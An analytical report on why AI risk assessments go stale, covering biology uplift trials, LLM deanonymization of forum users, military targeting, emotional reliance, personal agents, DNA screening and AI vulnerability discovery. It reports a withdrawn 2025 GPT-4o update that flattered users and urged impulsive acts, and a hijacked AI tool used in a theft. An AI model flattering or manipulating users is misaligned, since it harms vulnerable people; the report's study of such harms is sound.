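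Trials have found larger effects when the result is a plan or an answer. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for recreating a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as "almost five times more likely", which is true only if success is rare without AI. If 5 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds means that 20 percent succeed with a model. If 40 percent succeed with the internet alone, 76 percent succeed with a model, which is less than twice as many.

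Transformer reports that, according to AISI's internal studies, novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. Some people in both Active Site groups also succeeded at such tasks. Without a comparison group, AISI's finding does not show how much the models contributed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of biology, using tasks done on a computer. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

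Using models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

On the eighth set, novices scored 0.53 out of 1 with models and 0.58 without, which is no real difference. Every participant had received the scientific paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model would have helped most with finding that paper. If they are right, uplift may depend heavily on whether someone already has the key source. The instructions also lacked a section by mistake, so the result is hard to interpret.

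### Models that score higher without the novice

In the same study, models working alone often outscored novices who used models. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 0.49 and the assisted novices 0.25. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. The models could often give good answers, but the novices failed to obtain them or did not use them.

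Overruling a model improves the result only if the person's own answer is more likely to be right. Someone who gets about 5 percent of the questions right unaided will rarely have the better answer, and may not know when they do. About 83 percent of the participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. Novices may also have asked worse questions, since they could leave out an important detail, whereas a model working alone received each problem in full.

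The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. The novices could consult several models and search the web, which probably helped. A few had also found the exam questions online, which may explain some of their advantage.

A trial with assisted novices measures the person and the model together, and the person may ignore a correct answer from the model. When an agent acts on its own conclusions, the model's own score is a better guide to the outcome than such a trial. Some laboratory steps already work without a person in between. For example, robot scripts written by a model succeeded in all three real runs by Liu and colleagues. A developer could therefore find little uplift among novices even though the same model does the work well when connected to the right equipment. However, removing the person also removes a check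 on errors, as the faulty plate at Ginkgo showed.

### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

The two large trials used many of the same models, but the models more than tripled accuracy on computer-based tasks and made little difference to laboratory work. The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge. A model can describe how to handle cells, but a beginner may still contaminate them or fail to see that they are dying. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* similarly says that nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed. Participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both Active Site groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. Participants with models also became less convinced between weeks two and eight that the models were helping.

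The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. In the team's pilot simulations, models raised success at growing cells only from 53 to 58 percent, but at joining DNA from 58.5 to 85.5 percent. In the trial, models helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. They did not help with joining DNA, where much of the difficulty comes before the hands-on work begins.

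*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a SecureBio and RAND analysis, looked for the cause in participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. To join the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a stock of 17 and a method suited to those pieces. They could do both on a computer. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 seem to have failed at the bench.

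But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt. Their counts for the model group are as follows.

| Outcome of the DNA task | People (of 77) |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
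| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked, nearly twice as many as failed with a workable plan. Of the other 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. If all 60 had had a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, a rate 1.75 times the control group's. This estimate is generous, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work.

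SecureBio has some stake in the matter because it developed the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks whose practical relevance the trial had put in doubt. But its account agrees with the trial team's. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences for this task, and that people with access to models requested materials sooner than the control group but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told the Hindustan Times that the models gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

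The Los Alamos team had the same problem while designing its pilot. It first tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with speech and video, but volunteers often got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1, with a mode for longer research, seemed to solve this. The volunteers still had no laboratory experience, so the improvement came from the advice.

Wrong advice does not explain every failure. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed, and the reanalysis covers only one of the five tasks. But it does show that people can fail in the laboratory for reasons other than a lack of laboratory skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also published by SecureBio, point out that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean any know-how that an experiment requires. They argue that some misuse would take only basic laboratory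 skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells in eight weeks without a teacher or a chatbot, but only 7 percent completed the core sequence.

How long the null result holds depends on which explanation is right. If the main obstacle was novices' lack of manual skill, the result should hold until machines or hired workers do the manual work, or until models get much better at teaching manual skills. If the main obstacle was wrong advice, it will hold only until the advice improves. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes the researchers had found, and handle poorly written questions better. The finding that models do not help novices join DNA may therefore no longer be true of current AI, but the later steps remain difficult.

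Repeating the trial with current models would help to show which explanation is right. The model group should now do much better at joining DNA if the problem was wrong advice, but about as badly as before if it was poor manual skill. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until there are results, an assessor who cannot tell which explanation is right should assume the shorter lifetime for the assessment.

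### How quickly the results age

These trials take time, and models improve in the meantime. The table lists one leading model from each trial, with its age when the results appeared and in December 2026.

| Trial | Model (release) | Results published | Age at publication | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot | o1 (December 2024) | December 2025 | 12 months | 24 months |
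| Active Site trial | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | February 2026 | 9 months | 19 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | o3 (April 2025) | February 2026 | 10 months | 20 months |

The available models changed even during the Active Site trial. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared. The delay between testing and publication is harder to judge for AISI's finding, because the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a report that combines two years of testing.

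The improvement over such periods can be large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22 percent, and novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored 28 percent using 2025 models. The Hindustan Times reported that by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own. A novice who asked one of these models for help would start from much better answers, although the Active Site trial shows that a high score on such a test does not guarantee success in the laboratory.

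The Active Site result is evidence about the models of mid-2025, not their successors. It could also become outdated for those older models, because users who learned to ask better questions, or connected the models to software that checks DNA sequences, might avoid the errors that held the participants back. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case or applying them to models with added tools.

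Faster trials tend to be smaller. Reflection tested Beam before its release, so the result was current, but the trial had only 20 participants and no laboratory work. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to an essay published by METR (2026). According to the essay, the money is less of a barrier than people might assume, since LAB-Bench cost an estimated $2.9 million, and AI companies could share the expense. The time is harder to reduce, because someone has to read hundreds of pages of conversation to find where a model gave wrong advice. The SecureBio and RAND analysis appeared more than 14 months after the last session.

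A positive result in a later trial would not imply an equal rise in the risk of attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the present risk comes from people whose chance of success would rise fivefold, and the rest comes from accidents and from people the models would not help.

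## New users and new settings

The participants in an uplift trial stand in for the users an assessor has in mind. Once a model is on the market, its real users may be quite different, and they may use it in ways that nobody considered during testing. Four changes of this kind can make a model more dangerous while the model and its tools stay the same:

- *Different users:* a person or institution with other aims, data or weapons starts using it.
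- *More users:* more people use it, or use it more often, for something that did little harm while it was rare.
- *More trust:* people check its answers less, or come to depend on it.
- *More authority:* people let it act for them, with access to their accounts and money.

The effects of these changes can multiply, as the factors do in the expected-harm formula that Anterola and colleagues use for attacks. If a model's error rate stays the same, but people use it three times as often, miss three times as large a share of its mistakes, and lose three times as much from each missed mistake, the expected loss is 27 times as large.

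### Different users: military targeting

Developers forbid terrorists to use their chatbots, but the products are open to almost anyone. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* describes University of Cambridge research, published in July 2026, which found that members of the militant group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and two other chatbots for combat operations and weapons engineering as well as propaganda.

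Regular armed forces are also new users of general-purpose models. Maven is an AI-enabled targeting system from the American software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November.

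Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The public evidence therefore does not show that Claude contributed to the deaths.

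Before the war, a capability test could have measured how accurately Claude summarised reports or described images. Good results would not have ruled out a disaster like Minab, because an accurate summary of an outdated file still contains outdated information. The test also could not have shown how old the military's information was, whether officers would act on warnings, or how long they would have to check each target.

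Staffing alone could make a large difference. If one officer needed an hour to check a target properly, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take about 42 officers working around the clock. Ten officers would have less than 15 minutes for each check. A human would make the final decision in both cases, but the smaller team would be much less likely to notice that a building had become a school.

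A threshold based on how much a system helps novices also doesn't cover users like an air force, which already has weapons, the authority to use them and trained staff. For such a user, even a small improvement in the speed of choosing targets can have large effects.

### More users: identifying people for a few dollars

People who post under a pseudonym often reveal enough for a skilled investigator to work out who they are. Most have been safe because few investigators would spend hours on an ordinary account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents had removed that protection.

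Their main test used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web access to name each person, allowing it to decline to guess. They also ran tests on Reddit users and on scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published with some details removed.

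| People | Correctly identified | Share of the agent's guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News members | 67% | 90% |
| Two smaller groups of Reddit users | 25% to 52% | 72% to 90% |
| 33 interviewed scientists | 27% | 82% |

The figures for the scientists are less certain, because there was no answer key and the researchers had to judge each match by hand.

Each attempt by the agent cost $1 to $4. If a human investigator needs three hours per account, investigating 10,000 accounts would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. The agent would cost $10,000 to $40,000 for the same number of accounts. Lermen and colleagues point out that the agent uses the same clues a skilled person would recognise, so the main change is the price. They used publicly available models and expect that almost anyone with bad intentions will eventually be able to do the same.

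The success rates would probably be lower for people who take care to stay anonymous. Everyone in the Hacker News test had once been willing to link their account to their real name, and such people may reveal more about themselves. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better to real use, but the share of guesses that are right also depends on how many people can be found.

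The agent named the wrong person for about 7 percent of the Hacker News members. Suppose only 100 accounts in a group of 1,000 belong to people who can be found, and the agent makes wrong guesses at the same rate for everyone. It would name 67 people correctly and about 74 incorrectly, so more than half of its guesses would be wrong. A stalker or an angry crowd might not check the guesses, and these new users would then also endanger people who never wrote the posts.

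An earlier test of summarising, searching or comparing texts would have shown only that the system was a useful office assistant. Testing whether it refused harmful requests would not have helped much either, because the individual tasks look harmless, and Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably detect this kind of misuse. A test of the whole task, like theirs, could have revealed the ability, but not how many people would use it or how much online privacy had depended on the cost of an investigator's time.

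### More trust: emotional reliance

A chatbot's friendly tone does little harm to someone asking for a recipe, but the risk is different when a lonely or mentally ill person turns to the same chatbot every day. 24tv.ua's *Молодежь все чаще обращается к ИИ вместо психологов*, a news report on a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, puts the share who had used AI for help with psychological problems at 34.1 percent in 2026. Earlier estimates were 22.2 percent for 2024 and 24.1 percent for 2025, though differences between the surveys may account for part of the rise.

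OpenAI noticed the change in its users after a failed release. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the usual test results had looked good and that people in a small trial had liked the model. The company's safety tests focused on malicious users. It was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this part of its pre-release checks.

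The update to the model was part of the cause, but OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. A flattering answer matters more to someone deciding whether to stop seeing their family than to someone choosing a title for an essay.

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimate of how many users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the figure at about 0.15 percent of users in a given week, which would be 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models.

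OpenAI ran a new test for emotional reliance on a model that was already in use. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 out of 1, and the version released on 3 October scored 0.976. The August model had launched without a score for emotional reliance because the test did not yet exist.

The improvement was probably smaller than these scores suggest. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to do poorly. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations about emotional reliance found 42 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated the reduction in actual use at about 80 percent. Across OpenAI's mental-health tests, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

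The tests have since become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and respond to what it writes. OpenAI now checks every reply instead of only the last, and has separate tests for teenagers. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 with simulated users and 0.921 on the teenage test. On self-harm, it did significantly worse than its predecessor with simulated users, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. The company said it would investigate the difference.

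A simulated conversation still cannot show what months of use do to a person. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of 2,028 British adults that comes closer to showing this. Each participant talked to one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, and none changed during the trial.

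In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Participants in every group became sadder when their conversations ended, and those with warm versions were about 6 points sadder on average. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may reflect the end of the study. Four weeks of conversation did not detectably improve participants' psychological or social health.

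A one-session test would therefore have made the warm versions look better than they were. User ratings can also make a model look better than it is. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Users gave the more worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had used the same kind of rating to train the update it withdrew.

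Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the models, the people giving ratings or users' trust in AI had changed. An assessor would need to know which, because retraining the model would help if the models had changed but might do little otherwise.

It is still unclear how much harm emotional reliance causes. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes mixed results for companion chatbots, with some studies associating heavy use with more loneliness and others finding less loneliness or no measurable effect. In the survey of young Americans,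 those who had recently used AI for support had 2.29 times the odds of significant depressive symptoms, but people who are already depressed may be more likely to seek such support. The AI users were also more likely to turn to friends and family.

An earlier capability test would have shown that a chatbot could write fluent, sympathetic replies, and a safety test could have checked whether it gave dangerous instructions. But neither test could have shown who would rely on those replies or what they would give up to do so.

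### More authority: personal agents

If a chatbot misreads a shop's refund policy, the user may notice the bad advice before acting on it, but a personal agent that makes the same mistake can send an email or spend money based on it. The model's error rate may be no higher, but more of its errors lead to actions that the user hasn't checked.

People have been quick to give such agents access to their accounts. Meta's agent, Muse, had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to an estimate in The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

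OpenAI introduced its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps and use saved passwords to sign in to websites, although OpenAI says the model never sees the passwords. When an agent has no task, it looks for ways to help, but in this mode it can only read and cannot send messages or change anything. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that Dots were available worldwide on the Plus plan and switched on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. In one example, an agent notices that the price of a television has dropped since the user bought it, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

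The approval step keeps a person in control only if that person reads and understands the request. Read-only access also limits the damage an agent can do, but the agent can still see private information. As The Indian Express notes, these agents work best with broad access to people's data and accounts, so users have a reason to keep granting more.

Sharkey and colleagues recommended an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances. Users of a personal agent expand its affordances themselves each time they connect an app. Testers can check common combinations, but 4,000 apps make about 8 million pairs, and many people will connect more than two apps.

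A theft in October 2026 showed a risk of giving AI tools access to a company's systems. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported the following month. Futurism's report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacking of this tool, which was Binance's own, was the only new element, and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps.

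An attacker who takes over such a tool can use whatever access its owner has given it, without needing an AI system of their own. But the theft had several other steps, so the $6.3 billion does not measure the damage that one hijacked tool can do. An attack on a personal agent would usually expose much less money than an attack on a company's tool like Binance's, but the same weakness might affect millions of people.

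An earlier test of the tool could have shown how well it worked and whether it resisted known attacks, but not the value of what Binance would later let it access. Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If an attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts has a 90 percent chance of finding no failures. Yet if the agents of 10 million people each met that attack once, it would succeed about 1,000 times.

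OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nearly four weeks before it introduced Dots, the agents that use the model. Six days after publishing the card, it acknowledged a similar limit by adding a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings."

### Three layers of evaluation

Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a broader kind of testing before any of these cases. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, described three layers:

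- *Capability:* what the system and its technical parts do.
- *Human interaction:* what happens to the people who use it, including whether it works for them and how it affects them over time.
- *Systemic impact:* what it does to institutions, the economy, society and the natural environment.

Their example is false information. A capability test measures how often a model gets facts wrong. A study of human interaction examines whether people believe the errors, which may depend on how an app labels AI-written text. A systemic study examines whether trust in the news falls, which also depends on whether a society has reliable fact-checkers. Evaluators need not study the layers in order, and a finding in one can suggest what to look for in another.

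The proposal follows the same safety engineering tradition as the argument that safety is not a property of a model. Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient." When they surveyed the tests available in October 2023, they found few at the other two layers and very little testing for harms to people's autonomy. One of their examples was a chatbot that gains someone's trust and then nudges them towards unsafe behaviour. This hazard is close to emotional reliance, which OpenAI made a standard part of its tests two years later.

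The table applies the two outer layers to the four cases.

| Case | A question about human interaction | A question about systemic impact |
|---|---|---|
| Military targeting | Do officers notice a wrong target in the time they have? | Does faster targeting lead to more civilian deaths? |
| Identifying anonymous people | Can someone with no experience of investigation do it? | Do people stop discussing sensitive subjects online? |
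| Emotional reliance | Do regular users see their friends less? | Do communities lose other sources of support? |
| Personal agents | Do users read a request before they approve it? | Can one attack affect many companies at once? |

Work on the outer layers has grown unevenly since 2023. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Google DeepMind described how it applied a broader range of tests to its own models, and urged people working on present and future harms to share methods. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on the systemic layer by proposing ways to measure how well a society could withstand the risks of advanced AI. Microsoft and Google DeepMind both accept, according to the paper, that harm depends on the surrounding conditions, but those conditions are harder to measure.

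Emotional reliance has received the most thorough study at the human-interaction layer, in work that includes the trial by Kirk and colleagues and the analysis of Claude conversations. This is partly because AI companies hold the conversations and can recruit ordinary people for experiments, whereas they have no such access to military operations. Systemic effects are harder to measure in any field because many other things change at the same time and there is rarely a comparable society without the technology.

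### Failures of deployment or of assessment

A developer could object that none of this makes its capability assessment wrong. If a military relies on old intelligence, or a company gives a poorly protected tool too much access, the organisation using the model has made the mistake. That organisation knows its own staff, data and security far better than the developer. A developer that had to foresee every use could never finish an assessment, and its customers might take less care if they thought someone else was responsible.

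*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic system, with 94 percent accuracy at both. The first randomised the system's introduction to allow a comparison with earlier care, and it records each time a doctor overrules the system and watches for changes in performance. The second let doctors use the system as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can justify keeping the system with much more confidence, and no measurement by the developer beforehand could have given the second hospital the same evidence.

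An assessment rests partly on assumptions about who will use the model, how far they will trust it and what they will let it do. If those assumptions become false, the assessment may no longer hold, even if the developer did nothing wrong.

The objection is also weaker when the developer runs the product, because it cannot then reasonably treat the setting as someone else's responsibility. OpenAI decides what Dots can connect to, when they need approval and which customers get them by default. It can also see how people use ChatGPT, and it used that information to estimate emotional attachment and write new tests.

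When another organisation runs the system, the developer can at least state the conditions under which its assessment holds, such as a spending limit or enough time for a person to check each decision. The customer can then compare those conditions with its own. This works only if someone tells the developer when the conditions change. In the case of Maven, Amodei did not know months after the strike whether Claude had played any part in it, and the Pentagon had not published the findings from which he might have learned this.

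## Defences, rival models and the moving point of comparison

The harm a capability does depends partly on the defences against it. If these improve, an old assessment may overstate the danger, and the developer may keep restrictions that no longer serve a purpose. If they weaken, or if AI creates more work than defenders can handle, a capability that a developer reasonably tolerated can become dangerous. Rival companies matter too, because developers often judge a new model by how much it adds to what other models can already do.

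### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order custom-made DNA from companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how these companies can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer looks suspicious. The company then fills, delays or rejects the order.

In the chain model, screening lowers the chance of acquiring materials. In the earlier invented example where execution was fairly easy, a would-be attacker had a 0.5 chance of acquiring materials, and AI planning added 0.06 to the overall chance of success. If screening cut the chance of acquiring materials to 0.1, the same AI model would add only 0.012. If the screening later stopped working, that figure would go back up.

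American policy on screening has changed several times in under three years. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health-emergency agency, the White House issued a framework for federally funded scientists in April 2024. In May 2025 a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace it. An assessor who had counted the framework as a barrier at the start of 2025 then had reason to reassess it, even without any change in models or laboratories.

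The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and use screening software that NIST, the US standards agency, has tested. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

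Drew Endy of Stanford University told the journal Science that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress (reported in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A later administration can also revise it, and NIST's part depends on funding it may not receive. About 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt American standards to sell to American customers, which would extend the policy's reach.

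Screening also needs maintenance. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that researchers found a gap in the screening software in 2025 and the companies shipped fixes before the study appeared. The biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio welcomed the new policy. But a day after the policy's release, Monrad and colleagues (2026) warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening might become less robust than they had hoped, and said they would change their priorities if it did.

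An assessor writing in late 2026 should give the screening policy little weight until it takes effect, and should then check whether it covers the kind of actor in the threat model. A threshold that measures uplift as a ratio may not reflect the benefit of screening, because screening can lower the success rate by the same proportion with and without AI, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

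A model that finds a software flaw helps whoever acts on the flaw first. The software's maintainers have to confirm the report, then write and release a fix, which users have to install. AI has greatly sped up the discovery of flaws, and the public catalogue of known flaws passed 100,000 new entries in 2026 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026).

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It lets selected companies and open-source projects use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. The security company VulnCheck has followed the results. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in early September, 202 of which Anthropic had marked as fixed. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)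 counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that another 4,866 flaws were with maintainers. At 15 fixes every two months, clearing them would take about 54 years. Overall progress is probably better than this suggests, because the public record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). But some reports waste maintainers' time. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

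So far, attackers have not exploited most of the software flaws found with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck could confirm attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for other flaws. The share for all flaws was 1.4 percent in early 2026, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023, according to iXBT's *ИИ выявляет в два раза больше уязвимостей в ПО* (2026).

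The number of exploited flaws can grow even when the share exploited stays small and steady. If attackers exploit 1.4 percent of flaws, a rise from 50,000 flaws to 100,000 increases the number exploited from 700 to 1,400. The actual increase is disputed. VulnCheck found 10 percent more exploited flaws while the number of published flaws rose by 45 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google's count rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, an increase of 71 percent. Google must be using a much stricter definition, since VulnCheck counted nearly 500 in six months.

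Defenders also seem to have less time to fix flaws. In VulnCheck's data, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack on it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A fix that reached users 100 days after publication would have come before the typical attack in 2025 but after it in 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29 to 23 percent.

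Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, thinks AI currently helps defenders more than attackers, partly because software companies are finding their own flaws first. That is a reasonable reading of the figures, but the advantage depends on people continuing to fix the flaws AI finds. If the backlog of unfixed flaws grows and attackers obtain models as good as the defenders', AI's ability to find flaws will become more dangerous.

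### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds to what people could already do without it. It is sensible to consider this before releasing a model, because keeping the model private may achieve very little if anyone can already download an equally capable one. Reflection made this kind of comparison when it tested Beam against a rival model instead of against the internet alone.

The difficulty is that each release becomes part of the comparison for the next one. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of success with existing tools, and every company will release a model only if it raises that chance by less than a quarter compared with the best model already available. Suppose also that each new model raises it by a fifth.

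| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 1.4% | 20% | 44% |
| Fifth | 2.5% | 20% | 149% |
| Tenth | 6.2% | 20% | 519% |

All ten models pass, yet the attacker's chance of success is now six times what it was at the start. If the companies had compared every model with the original starting point, the second would have failed. This can happen even if ten different companies release one model each and each truthfully says that its model added little.

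Tests of real models can show the same drift. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models examined old software containing 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. A company comparing only the two Mythos models might report no clear change, because a gain of four on such a short test could be chance, even though the gain of 14 since Sonnet 4.5 is clear.

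Some of that gain may come from memory, because the newer models recognised many of the older bugs when Anthropic asked about them. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

An assessment of marginal risk can also go out of date because a rival's model becomes harder to misuse. A developer may release a model with weak safeguards, arguing that a similar one is already available. If the rival then withdraws its model or protects it better, the first developer's model may become the easiest to misuse, even though it has not changed.

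### Anthropic's policy and frozen baselines

In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.4, in force since July, therefore lets the company take rivals into account under certain conditions.

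In the risk reports that it publishes regularly, Anthropic has to describe the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge a significant risk even if its own contribution is small. Extra requirements apply if it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It then has to:

- compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors;
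- explain how the comparison affected its judgement;
- set out any benefits of continuing;
- describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

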